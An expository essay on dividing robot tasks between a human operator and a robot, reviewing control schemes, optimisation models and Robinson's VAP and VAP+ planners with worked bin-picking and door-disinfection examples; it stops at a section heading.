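# Human-robot intervention planning: dividing work between an operator and a robot by what each does well

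## The operator and the robot as two parts of one system

Human-robot intervention planning means deciding which parts of a task a person should do and which a robot should do, when the robot cannot reliably manage the whole task alone. This can happen before or during the work. It matters because many machines that people call autonomous still need occasional help. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) gives the examples of a robotic vacuum cleaner stuck in a tight corner and the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan.

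A robot arm might have to pick one item out of a bin of jumbled objects and put it on a tray. A camera photographs the bin, and software separates the objects in the picture, finds the right one, and works out where and at what angle the gripper should take hold. The arm moves down, grips the item, and carries it to the tray. The software may identify two objects of the same colour as one, the gripper may catch a neighbouring object, or the item may slip. A person could step in at any of these points by clicking on the right item in the camera picture, turning the gripper to a better angle, driving the arm with a joystick, or reaching into the bin and pulling the objects apart.

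Each of these is an *intervention*, meaning any point at which the operator does or decides something the robot would otherwise do or decide. The *operator* is the person who supervises, helps or drives the robot, on site or remotely. Zilberstein gives three reasons why an intervention can help. The operator may see or understand the situation better than the robot, may be able to do something the robot cannot, such as climbing stairs, or may be better at something both can do, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. An agent's *competence* is how well it does a given subtask, and one can measure it by success rate, time or another metric.

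### Who has control, and who may change it

An operator and a robot can combine their efforts in two basic ways, which Sheridan and Verplank called trading and sharing in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Under *traded control* they take turns, as when the operator takes the joystick, grips the item and then returns control of the arm to the robot. Under *shared control* both act on the same motion at the same time, as when the operator steers while software nudges the gripper away from the wall of the bin.

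Robinson (2021), in *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Louisville, points out that even a robot under direct steering usually has software that turns the operator's commands into motor movements. Robinson therefore treats direct control and autonomy as regions of a spectrum.

The *level of autonomy* is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the robot does without the operator. *Variable autonomy* means that this level changes while the robot is working. It is also called adjustable, sliding or adaptive autonomy. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* and found the terms used so loosely that they wrote their own definition.

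Control schemes differ in who may change the robot's level of autonomy. Suppose the arm has failed three times to grip the same item. Under *human-initiative control*, only the operator may change the level, so the arm keeps trying until the operator notices and takes over. Under *robot-initiative control*, only the robot's software may change it, and the software might stop the arm and switch the operator to joystick control. Under *mixed-initiative control*, either may change it. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, adopt a strict version of this definition, from the roboticists Jiang and Arkin, under which both sides must have the authority to seize control. A robot that can only ask for help, and must accept a refusal, does not qualify, and Reinmund and colleagues class it under human initiative.

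### The trouble with a single scale

Sheridan and Verplank also listed ten levels of automation, which later authors copied and adapted many times. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto it. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

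Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, draws automation and human control as two separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for a lot of both. The list instead puts them at opposite ends of one line, so that more of one apparently means less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated, which lets the surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could. Shneiderman allows for exceptions, such as an airbag, which has to act before anybody could intervene, and piano playing, where the pianist does not want help. He also gives a case of automation taken too far, the MCAS flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the user manual did not describe and pilots had not been trained to override.

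Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, criticize the scale for a different reason. They argue that "autonomy" combines self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do unaided, with self-directedness, which is what people allow it to do unaided. A machine can be high on one and low on the other, so a single number cannot describe both. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness because NASA, fearing a costly failure, had a large team of engineers micromanage them. When people instead give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, they are over-trusting it.

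These objections seem right about using the levels to guide design, but they are weaker against using them only to label the modes of one particular robot. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. The debate continues, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates Shneiderman's two axes against the one-dimensional view.

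Intervention planning faces a further practical difficulty, which Robinson illustrates with picking. A robot may have control for more than 90 per cent of the time a pick takes, but if the operator does two of the eight subtasks, the robot's share of subtasks is 75 per cent. A planner cannot tell from either figure which two subtasks the operator does. A finer scale would not fix this. Five subtasks can be divided between two agents in 32 ways, and ten of those give the robot exactly three subtasks. "Level three" could mean any of the ten, and they may perform very differently.

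### Dividing the work as an optimisation

The division is clearer when written out as an *autonomy-level plan*, a list that assigns each subtask to the operator or to the robot. For the bin, the plan might have the operator find the item and the robot choose the grip, lift the item, and place it.

Number the subtasks from 1 to n. Let rᵢ be the cost of subtask i if the robot does it, and hᵢ the cost if the operator does it. Let xᵢ be 1 if the plan gives subtask i to the robot and 0 if it gives it to the operator. The planner then looks for the values of x that make the total cost as small as possible:

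minimise Σᵢ [ xᵢ · rᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) · hᵢ ]

The planner can minimize time, money, effort or a weighted mix of these. To maximize the chance of success instead, it multiplies the subtasks' probabilities of success, assuming they are independent, and looks for the division of work with the largest product.

If there is nothing else to consider, the planner compares rᵢ with hᵢ for each subtask and picks the smaller, so it needs only n comparisons to choose among 2ⁿ plans. Robinson's first algorithm depends on this shortcut, so he requires a cost measure in which each subtask's contribution does not depend on the rest of the plan.

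Real operators and robots have limits, and the limits tie the choices together:

- Sensing and reach rule some choices out. If the camera cannot see an item under the others, xᵢ must be 0. If the bin stands in a radioactive room, any subtask that needs hands in the bin must have xᵢ = 1.
- Attention is a budget. If subtask i takes aᵢ minutes of the operator's attention and the operator has A minutes to give, then Σᵢ (1 − xᵢ) · aᵢ ≤ A.
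- Delay adds a cost at each handover, because the operator has to look up, take in the scene and get hold of the controls.
- Fatigue makes hᵢ rise with the amount of work the operator has already done.

Handover delay alone can make it a mistake to assign each subtask to whichever of the operator and the robot does it better. Suppose a task has four subtasks, and the operator is three seconds faster than the robot at each of the second and fourth. Giving those two to the operator saves six seconds but creates three handovers. If each handover takes five seconds, the plan is nine seconds slower than leaving the robot to do everything.

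Delay affects safety as well as speed. Zilberstein cites driving research in which drivers who had not scanned a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it did not slow down enough. A plan that hands the driver the wheel two seconds before a bend therefore assigns the subtask to an agent who is not yet competent to do it.

Engineers solve versions of this problem with standard software. In *Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration* (2024), the solver includes the time a person needs to finish their current job before starting a new one. *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Formulation for Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2021) covers several people and several robot arms, each with its own skill level at each task. It minimises total time while also accounting for quality and workload, and allows the figures for people to change over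 time.

Those figures are hard to get. Robinson notes that a machine's performance is easier to measure than a person's and more repeatable. The operator's costs and limits in the formula are therefore partly assumed. Together with assumptions about what the operator will do and wants, they make up the *operator model*. If this model is wrong, the optimiser will still return a plan that is optimal under the model, but the plan may not be optimal for the real operator.

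### Comparative advantage

Robinson uses comparative advantage, an idea from economics, to explain why an agent that is better at every task often shouldn't do all of them, because dividing the work can still improve the total result.

Suppose the operator and the robot each work at the same large bin, with the operator working by hand. Every item needs two subtasks, and the operator is faster at both.

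| | Choose item and grip | Move item to tray |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Robot | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

If the operator and the robot each handle their own items from start to finish, the operator takes 30 seconds per item and the robot takes 90. The operator completes 120 items an hour and the robot completes 40, for a total of 160.

If the robot only moves items, it can move 120 in an hour. Choosing the item and grip for all 120 takes the operator 1,200 seconds, which leaves 2,400 seconds to choose and move another 80 items alone. Although neither the operator nor the robot works any faster, the total rises by a quarter, to 200 items.

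The gain comes from having the operator choose items and the robot move them, even though the operator is better at both tasks. The robot could move two items in the time it takes to choose one, while the operator could move only half an item in the time the operator takes to choose one. With this division, each gives up less of the other task than its partner would.

This benefit depends on two conditions. First, the operator's time has to be scarce. If there were only one item to pick and the operator had nothing else to do, the operator should just pick it. Second, handovers have to be quick. If switching attention to the robot's side takes the operator five extra seconds for each item the robot moves, the hourly total drops from 200 to 180. At ten seconds, it drops to 160, which eliminates the benefit.

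A deeper objection is that the numbers in the table may change when work is reassigned. Early attempts to divide labour used fixed lists of strengths. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) traces the practice to Fitts' list, which gave people the work that needed judgement and flexibility and gave machines the repetitive, precise or dangerous work. Bradshaw and colleagues call the assumption behind replacing a person with a machine in this way the "substitution myth". Automating one subtask changes the others. For example, an operator who only clicks on items, and no longer watches the arm, may be slower to notice that the gripper is slipping.

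Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, add that each member should contribute what is best for the team, which may differ from what that member does best alone. In a small pilot, they had twelve people, in teams of two to eight, find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Around 60 per cent of the talk consisted of updates on progress and on where the blocks were. No robots took part, and the researchers call the results too early to be conclusive. Still, such messages take time, and a plan that lists only who does what omits them. A planner can in principle still optimise the division of work by letting the score for each assignment depend on the whole plan, but it can't simply compare the operator's score with the robot's on each subtask.

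### Markov decision processes

A plan fixed in advance also has no answer to a dropped item. Planners that need one often use a *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step choice under chance. It consists of states (the situations the system can be in), actions (what the system can do in each), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) and costs. The word "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Solving the model gives a policy, a rule that names an action for every state. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state s, then

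V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′.

Suppose the state in the bin is "gripper above the item" and the robot has two actions, trying to grip the item or asking the operator. A try takes 10 seconds, and a failed one leaves the item where it was. Asking takes 25 seconds and always works. If each try succeeds with probability p, trying until it works takes 10/p seconds on average, which is faster than asking when p is above 0.4. The robot should therefore try in a tidy bin where p is 0.7, which takes about 14 seconds on average, and ask immediately in a cluttered one where p is 0.3 and trying would take about 33.

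Zilberstein distinguishes systems that ignore possible human help when planning from those that include it, and he puts the vacuum cleaner and Curiosity in the first group. A planner that includes help has to model the operator, which is difficult because people tire, make mistakes, improve with practice and take time to switch from other tasks. If tiredness affects the result, it has to be part of the state, but the robot usually cannot observe it directly. A partially observable Markov decision process handles this by planning with probabilities over the possible states, which requires much more computation.

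### Robinson's three claims

Robinson combines these ideas in section 1.3.3 of the dissertation, on how to assign levels of autonomy. He describes intervention planning as an optimisation over "two separate subsystems with independent competencies and constraints", the human and the robot, to find the best combination of both. Read loosely, this is close to a definition and hard to dispute. Read as a testable claim, it says that designers can measure the trade-offs well enough to compute a joint optimum, and that the result beats a division that an engineer picks by feel. The assumption of independence matters here, given what Bradshaw and colleagues say about substitution.

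Robinson then argues that choosing between the two sets of competencies is itself a competence, and that operators usually have far more of it than robots. The right choice often depends on things a robot cannot observe, including the operator's own state of mind. This argument is in tension with the first claim, because if software can compute the best division, it is not obvious why anyone should ask the operator. The two claims are compatible only when the operator knows something the formula leaves out and choosing does not take too much of the operator's attention. Robinson tries both approaches, letting operators set the level of autonomy on a bin-picking robot in his first experiment and leaving the choice to software in his second algorithm.

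Robinson warns that operators can make good use of a scale of autonomy only if it matches how they perceive the task, and observes that engineers and end users often see machines very differently. For example, a slider might automate subtasks in order of the robot's failure rate. An operator who thinks of the job as "find, grip, lift, place" might move it up one notch, expecting the robot to take over the finding, and discover that it has taken over the placing. Robinson thinks such a mismatch could make performance worse than having no slider. The same worry applies to the rest of the operator model, including the designer's beliefs about what the operator wants from the robot.

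The questions behind these claims are still current. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) lists two major challenges for the field: how to allocate tasks, and how users perceive robots and adjust their autonomy. Evidence on the three claims comes from seven settings: bin picking, disinfection, office software, delivery, rescue, assistive arms and driverless taxis. A computed division of tasks supports the first claim if it holds up when real people do the operator's share. The second claim requires operators to choose the level of autonomy at least as well as software does on the same task. The third is best judged by cases in which the robot worked as its designers intended but the operator was still worse off or wanted something else.

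## A bin-picking robot whose operator sets the level of autonomy

Robinson first tested operators' judgement with a robot that picks up objects. He wrote an algorithm, the Variable Autonomy Planner (VAP), that reduces the many ways of dividing a task to positions on one slider, and let people choose the position. *Quantitative Variable Autonomy Levels for Traded Control in a Pick-and-Place Task*, a 2019 conference paper, first presented the algorithm and the experiment, and concludes that VAP allows users to "effectively and intuitively select optimal autonomy levels".

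VAP works on tasks that form a chain, in which each subtask can begin only when the previous one has finished. For every subtask the designer supplies two modules, one in which software does the work and one in which the operator does it through a screen or joystick. Setting up and running the planner takes four steps:

1. The designer runs each automatic module under typical conditions and records how often it fails.
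2. The designer sorts the subtasks by that failure rate.
3. The operator gets a slider. At position 0 the robot does everything, and each further position gives the operator one more subtask, starting with the one at which the software fails most often.
4. Before each subtask, the controller compares the subtask's rank with the position of the slider and starts either the automatic module or the operator's controls.

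Suppose a pick has five subtasks, and the software fails 12 per cent of the time at choosing the gripper's angle, 8 per cent at identifying the item, 6 per cent at closing the gripper, 4 per cent at locating the item and 1 per cent at moving the arm. At position 1 the operator chooses the angle, at position 2 they also identify the item, at position 3 they also close the gripper, and so on up to position 5, where they do everything.

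For K subtasks, the slider offers K + 1 of the 2ᴷ possible plans, which is 6 of 32 for five subtasks and 11 of 1,024 for ten. An operator can try out six settings and learn what each one does, but the slider excludes most plans. In the example, no setting lets the operator identify the item and leave the angle to the robot.

### Why the operator holds the slider

VAP ranks the plans but does not choose among them. The ranking relies on failure rates averaged over whatever conditions the designer tested, and conditions may change within a day as the parts in a tidy bin become tangled. Robinson estimates how much worse a planner performs when the modules' true performance varies around the measured averages. Under his assumptions about that variation, a planner that relies on the averages does only marginally better than random guessing.

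The designer therefore leaves what is uncertain to the operator, who can see on the camera that the bin is a tangle. The designer also doesn't need to measure the operator, because the order of the slider's positions depends only on the robot's failure rates. The operator's skill, tiredness and view of the day's conditions affect which position the operator chooses.

Later theory gives this some support. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study teams in which software either answers a question itself or passes it to a person. The best rule is to pass the question on when the person is more likely to be right. To apply this rule, the software needs estimates accurate enough to show, in each case, which is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this requirement gets stricter as the person's expertise grows, and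 that software cannot meet it when the person relies on information the software cannot observe.

That limit on automatic choosers doesn't mean that people choose well. The operator has to make the same comparison between their own ability and the software's. Someone who can see the tangle may not know how well the software copes with tangles, or how reliable their own aim is. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves remark that people are typically not good at judging how confident to be.

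### Six modes on a Baxter arm

Robinson used one arm of a Baxter, a two-armed research robot from Rethink Robotics, with a two-finger gripper and a camera in the wrist. The objects lay on a table rather than in a bin, and the robot had to pick up a specified item from a set of four. The three scenes were a single item, several items, and a table cluttered with additional objects.

The operator could help in three ways. To set the gripper's position, the operator used a joystick to move a marker over the camera picture, and the gripper went to that point. To identify the item, the operator moved the same marker, and the software tracked the detected object nearest the marker. To set the gripper's angle, the operator twisted the joystick, which turned a line on the picture, and the gripper turned to match. A trial counted as a failure if the gripper missed or dropped the item, or if the recognition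 software chose the wrong one.

The robot's recognition software compared histograms of the camera image with stored pictures. Robinson chose this method because it would go wrong often enough to make human help worthwhile.

Six fixed modes combined these kinds of help. The table gives the failure rate and the average time per item for each.

| Mode | What the operator does | Single item | Several items | Clutter |
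|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10%, 32 s | 10%, 34 s | 45%, 29 s |
| 2 | Sets position | 5%, 58 s | 10%, 64 s | 20%, 51 s |
| 3 | Sets angle | 0%, 56 s | 0%, 49 s | 10%, 56 s |
| 4 | Identifies item | 5%, 55 s | 5%, 59 s | 15%, 55 s |
| 5 | Identifies item, sets angle | 0%, 56 s | 0%, 65 s | 5%, 52 s |
| 6 | Sets position and angle | 0%, 61 s | 0%, 58 s | 5%, 61 s |

Full autonomy was the fastest, taking about 32 seconds per item compared with about 57 for the other modes. But in clutter it failed nearly half the time, and the failure rate fell to 5 per cent when the operator did two of the subtasks.

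The same people then had trials in which they could choose the mode themselves and change it between trials.

| Scene | Failures | Time per item | Favoured mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 0% | 50 s | 3 |
| Several items | 0% | 46 s | 3 |
| Clutter | 5% | 51 s | 5 |

Robinson concludes that the operators found the best mode in every scene, and that they changed it correctly when the task got harder.

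### Did the operators find the best mode?

The number of attempts behind these percentages is unclear. Robinson reports 15 subjects in one place and 12 in another. He writes that with 12, each mode had four trials in each scene, but four trials cannot produce a 5 per cent failure rate unless each included several picks. Every rate in the tables is a multiple of 5, which would fit 20 attempts per mode and scene. Fifteen subjects would give five trials for each combination, or 20 attempts if each trial covered all four items. Robinson does not state this, but if it is right, a gap of five percentage points in the fixed modes is a single failure.

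A standard way to handle such small counts is the Wilson score interval, which Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026), in *Picking Bins Empty*, use to rank a robot's possible grips by past success. If k of n attempts fail and p̂ = k/n, the true failure rate plausibly lies between

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With 20 attempts, an observed failure rate of 45 per cent fits a true rate anywhere from 26 to 66 per cent, and an observed 5 per cent fits anything from 1 to 24. So the improvement from full autonomy to mode 5 in clutter is probably real. Mode 3 failed 10 per cent of the time in clutter, which fits a true rate of 3 to 30 per cent, and its difference from mode 5 could easily be chance. Because each person made several attempts, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these intervals suggest.

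The low failure rates under free choice are weak evidence that the operators chose well. Picking at random among modes 2 to 6 would have led to failure about 2 per cent of the time with a single item, 3 per cent with several and 11 per cent in clutter. The operators failed 0, 0 and 5 per cent of the time, a difference of roughly one or two failures per scene. Leaving the robot in mode 5 throughout would have matched the operators' failure rates, though at 58 seconds an item instead of 49.

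Even the gain in speed is doubtful. People were one to six seconds faster under free choice than in the fixed version of the mode they favoured. But practice, unlike the freedom to choose a mode, makes people quicker with a joystick. In a later picking experiment, Robinson found that people's first runs were usually poor and that they had improved substantially by their third. If the free-choice trials came last, practice could explain the whole difference. Robinson leaves open whether the gain is real.

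The best evidence that the operators chose well is which modes they favoured. Robinson treats a mode as best if it has the lowest failure rate and, among those, the shortest time. The operators favoured the best mode by that standard both with several items (mode 3) and in clutter (mode 5). With a single item they favoured mode 3, which tied with mode 5 at no failures and 56 seconds, so their choice was reasonable but not uniquely correct. Robinson gives only the favourite in each scene, not how many people chose it. The operators might also have moved from one subtask to two in clutter out of a habit of taking over more when things look difficult, without working out which mode was best.

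Whether these modes were the best depends on how much time it is worth spending to avoid a failure. With a single item, full autonomy was 24 seconds faster than mode 3 but failed 10 percentage points more often. Mode 3 is therefore better only if avoiding a failure is worth more than 24 / 0.10 = 240 seconds. The threshold is 150 seconds with several items and about 58 seconds in clutter, where the comparison is between full autonomy and mode 5.

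A dropped glass vial might well cause a four-minute delay. If the robot can simply try again, the delay is much shorter, and full autonomy would have been the better choice in the two easier scenes. Even in clutter, repeated autonomous attempts would take 29 / 0.55 ≈ 53 seconds on average to succeed, compared with about 55 for mode 5, and would use none of the operator's time. This assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but Töper and colleagues point out that grasping software that does not learn from experience is bound to repeat its mistakes.

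People may also choose a level of autonomy for reasons unrelated to performance. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and set the amount of assistance with a dial. More assistance lowered their sense of agency, roughly the feeling of being in control. Robinson's operators may have kept a subtask for themselves partly because they liked having something to do.

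The experiment also doesn't match the algorithm. Each position on a VAP slider keeps all the operator's subtasks from the previous position and adds one. Modes 2, 3 and 4 each give the operator a different single subtask, so they cannot all be positions on the same slider. With three subtasks that either agent can do, a VAP slider would have four positions, and the operator would do all three subtasks at the last one, which none of the six modes allows.

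Modes 1, 3 and 5, which include both of the operators' favourites, would fit on one slider, with the angle going to the operator first and identification second. But VAP would produce that order only if the software failed most often at the angle and next most often at identification, and Robinson reports failure rates for whole modes, not for each module. The experiment therefore tests how people choose among six plans, and tests VAP only indirectly.

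### Ranking by the robot's failures alone

Robinson argues that each position on the slider is the best possible plan for its number of automatic subtasks. The slider keeps the most reliable software in use, so swapping in any other automatic module would make the robot's share of the work worse. This leaves out what the swap does to the operator's share. Suppose a task has two subtasks, X and Y, with these chances of success:

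| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Operator | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The robot alone succeeds at both X and Y with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. It fails more often at Y, so VAP gives the operator Y first, which raises the joint probability to 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.738. Giving the operator X instead would raise it to 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. Giving the operator Y helps less because the operator is also worse at Y than at X, and only slightly better at it than the robot.

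A correct ranking of subtasks has to compare the robot's performance with the operator's. Let pᵢ be the robot's chance of success at subtask i and qᵢ the operator's. Moving subtask i from the robot to the operator multiplies the whole plan's chance of success by qᵢ/pᵢ, so the planner should give the operator the subtasks with the largest ratios first. The ratio is 1.10 for X and about 1.03 for Y. If the planner is minimising time, or another quantity that adds up over the subtasks, it should rank them by the robot's value minus the operator's.

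This correction keeps the simplicity that makes VAP attractive, because the slider would still have K + 1 positions. Unlike a ranking by the robot's failures alone, it would also show the operator where to stop, because moving the slider further makes the result worse once the ratio drops below 1.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used a comparison of this kind to divide photographs of the retina between doctors and an algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For each image they estimated the doctors' error minus the algorithm's error, and gave the algorithm the images with the largest difference. The error rate was about 5.5 per cent for doctors alone, about 4 per cent for the algorithm alone, and roughly 3.5 per cent with the best division. Part of the gain came from having more doctors look at each image left to them.

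Raghu and colleagues also tried a simpler ranking that used only the algorithm's uncertainty. It did worse than estimating both kinds of error, but it still beat full automation. This gives some support to Robinson's shortcut of looking only at the machine.

Robinson's order is correct whenever the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ falls as the robot's reliability rises. That happens if the operator is equally good at everything, or is best where the robot is worst. In the chapter after the experiment, he says that his approach depends on the operator being better at the things the robot is worse at. X and Y break that condition, and real tasks may often break it too, since an item half buried under others is hard for both software and people to identify. The Baxter experiment cannot show how often real tasks break the condition, because Robinson designed the task and the modules to meet it.

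For tasks that almost meet the condition, he suggests deliberately making a module worse, for example by adding a delay or a random chance of failure, until the order is correct. Operators differ from each other and from one day to the next, and ranking by the robot's failures was partly meant to avoid measuring them. Otherwise, it would be simpler to measure the operators and sort again.

Both rankings also assume that a subtask goes equally well whoever does the others, but the results in clutter cast some doubt on this. When the operator set only the angle, 10 per cent of picks failed, and when the operator only identified the item, 15 per cent failed. These rates are upper limits on the failures caused by the software's subtasks in each mode. Together, those subtasks include everything the software does under full autonomy, since it identified the item in the first mode and set the angle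 in the second. If the assumption held, full autonomy would therefore have failed on at most 25 per cent of picks, but it failed on 45 per cent.

With so few attempts, the gap could be due to chance. If it isn't, having a person do one subtask also improved the software's performance on its own part. Bradshaw and colleagues had this kind of side effect in mind when they criticised the "substitution myth".

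### What the operator cannot see from the slider

On the Baxter, giving the operator one subtask added about 24 seconds to a pick, and giving the operator a second added only about three more. Most of the added time came from involving a person at all. Because the slider's positions are evenly spaced, someone who moves it one position at a time might expect each step to add about as much time as the last, and so stop at one subtask when a second would have added very little.

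The slider's position also does not show the operator which subtask comes next, how often the software fails at it, or whether the operator is likely to do better. In Robinson's interface, the screens for setting the position and for identifying the item looked the same apart from the prompt. Marking the same spot on both could still give different results, because the first sent the gripper to the marker and the second sent it to whatever object the software had detected nearby. If the software had merged two touching objects into one, the operator could correct the mistake only on the first screen.

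The order of the subtasks stays fixed when conditions change. Robinson notes that a change in lighting would affect little besides object recognition. If recognition is second on the slider, after the angle, and the lights are dimmed, the operator can see what has gone wrong but can take over recognition only by taking over the angle as well.

A deeper limitation is that the operator sets the slider to suit picks on average, but a person may be needed for one particular pick. Kaipa (2016) describes a different arrangement for bin picking, also on a Baxter. The software tries to recognise each part and estimate its position and orientation, and it calls a remote human if uncertainty makes that fail. The operator therefore does not have to guess in advance how difficult the next pick will be. However, the software will not call for help when it has high confidence in a wrong estimate, whereas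 an operator who is already watching might notice the error.

This difference matters more as robots improve. *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that makes up to 600 picks an hour from densely filled bins, or one every six seconds, with 96 to 99 per cent of its grasps succeeding. The comparison with the Baxter is not quite fair, since the Pickalo software had computer models of the parts. Still, if the operator had to do even one subtask on every pick at the Baxter's pace, picking would take several times as long in order to prevent a few failures in a hundred.

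The picks that remain difficult are often the last ones in the bin, where a part lies in a corner or the robot cannot reach any of the grips an engineer has defined for that part. Töper and colleagues first tested software that relied on such predefined grips with three car parts, and it had a bin clearance rate of 50.9 per cent. They then added a second program that proposes new grips directly from the camera data whenever the first gets stuck, which raised the clearance rate to 100 per cent without an operator.

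## A disinfection robot for which an algorithm divides the work

The slider in Robinson's first algorithm left the final choice to the operator. His second algorithm, VAP+, has no slider. It uses measurements of how well the operator and the robot do each subtask to compute which of them should do it. VAP+ is therefore a direct test of the claim that designers can compute the best division of work.

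He tried it on ARNA (the Adaptive Robotic Nursing Assistant), a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera on its wrist. The robot's job was to disinfect a door handle with a spray or ultraviolet light.

### How VAP+ builds a plan

The first algorithm needed subtasks in a fixed order. VAP+ works on a task graph, in which each node is a subtask and arrows lead to the subtasks that can follow it. The graph can have several routes from start to goal, but no loops. The route can depend on who does the work. For example, ARNA has to identify the handle before it can line itself up with the door, but an operator who steers it into line can skip that step.

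Each node N has an expected cost E(N), the average cost of getting from there to the goal:

E(N) = μ(N) + Σ p(N→x) · E(x) + [1 − Σ p(N→x)] · c(N)

Here μ(N) is the cost of doing the subtask, such as its time, p(N→x) is the probability that it leads to subtask x, and c(N) is the cost of failing. The expected cost at the goal is zero, so the planner starts with the subtasks just before the goal and works backwards to the start, S. Where a subtask has alternative routes onward, the planner can choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

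The failure cost c(N) has to cover everything it takes to finish the job after a failure, because the recursion adds no further costs from that point. If c(N) is lower than the expected cost of carrying on, a module that fails more often will get a better score.

VAP+ then divides the work with a greedy rule, which means that it makes the best single change at each step and does not reconsider earlier ones:

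1. Start with the operator doing every subtask that an operator can do.
2. For each of these, compute what E(S) would be if the robot did it instead.
3. Give the robot the subtask that lowers E(S) most.
4. Repeat until no change lowers E(S).

The planner can continue beyond that point, choosing the least harmful change each time, to produce a plan for every level up to full automation. For K subtasks, it evaluates at most K(K + 1)/2 changes. With 20 subtasks, that is at most 210 changes, compared with more than a million possible plans. This speed matters if the robot has to replan during the job. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* notes that mixed-integer linear programming, a standard exact method, requires heavy computation, which limits its use while a robot is working.

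### Three subtasks worked by hand

Suppose the robot has to find the handle, line up with it and spray it, in that order. If any subtask fails, a cleaner takes over and finishes the job, which adds 200 seconds. The table gives the time and chance of success for each subtask.

| | Find | Line up | Spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 30 s, 50% | 20 s, 100% | 60 s, 90% |
| Robot | 35 s, 80% | 10 s, 50% | 20 s, 90% |

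With the operator doing everything, the expected costs are:

- Spray: 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80 seconds
- Line up: 20 + 80 = 100 seconds
- Find: 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 180 seconds

The planner now tries each change in turn. If the robot does the finding, the cost at the start falls to 35 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 155. The cost rises to 205 if the robot does the lining up and falls to 160 if it does the spraying. The planner therefore automates the finding, even though the operator is five seconds faster at it, because the robot fails less often.

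In the next round, automating the spraying would cut the time from 155 to 123 seconds, while automating the lining up would raise it to 195, so the planner automates the spraying. Automating the lining up as well would then raise the time to 179 seconds, so the planner stops, leaving the operator to line up the robot and the robot to do the rest.

### Disinfecting a door handle

In the real trial, ARNA began at a random angle to the door. It had to approach the handle, line up with the door, position its tool and sweep it around the handle. Robinson measured the movements, not whether the treatment killed germs. First, fifteen operators did each subtask by joystick, guided by the camera picture, and the robot's software did the same subtasks alone. Robinson then gave these measurements to VAP+ and had the operators carry out the resulting plans.

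The table gives the average figures, along with the plan that came out cheapest.

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | 0.90, 24 s | 0.37, 36 s | Robot |
| Align with the door | 0.50, 17 s | 0.32, 35 s | Operator |
| Correct the robot's position | 0.41, 13 s | 0.16, 49 s | Operator |
| Find the handle's extent | 0.67, 15 s | 0.23, 47 s | Operator |
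| Choose how to compute the sweep | 0.36, 24 s | 0.15, 13 s | Robot |
| Place the tool | 0.16, 11 s | 0.27, 15 s | Robot |
| Sweep around the handle | 0.13, 21 s | 0.15, 13 s | Robot |

This plan took 42.2 seconds. That is 17 per cent less than full automation, which took 50.7 seconds, and 51 per cent less than doing everything by hand, which took about 86. Letting the robot correct its own position as well would have taken 42.3 seconds. Robinson gives no measure of spread for these times, so that plan and this one are effectively tied.

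The first number in each cell is a probability whose meaning is unclear. Robinson calls it the chance of success, but it makes more sense as a failure rate. He counted a collision or a lost target against every module that had run up to that point, so the earliest subtasks would have the highest failure rates. The robot's figures do mostly fall along the chain, from 0.90 for identifying the target to 0.13 for the final sweep. This reading would also explain the plan, in which the operator keeps three subtasks that the robot does two to four times as fast but fails at considerably more often.

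If they are failure rates, the counting rule may distort the plan by attributing faults to a module that did not cause them. Having to retry a subtask by hand also counted as an extra kind of failure for the operators, even if the second attempt worked.

The robot's seven average times add up to 125 seconds, well above the 50.7 for full automation, so the costs are not the length of a run either. The recursion weights each subtask by the chance of reaching it, which might explain the gap, but nobody can recompute the totals because Robinson describes the failure costs only in words. The comparison between plans is more informative than the costs in seconds.

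### The price of planning for an average operator

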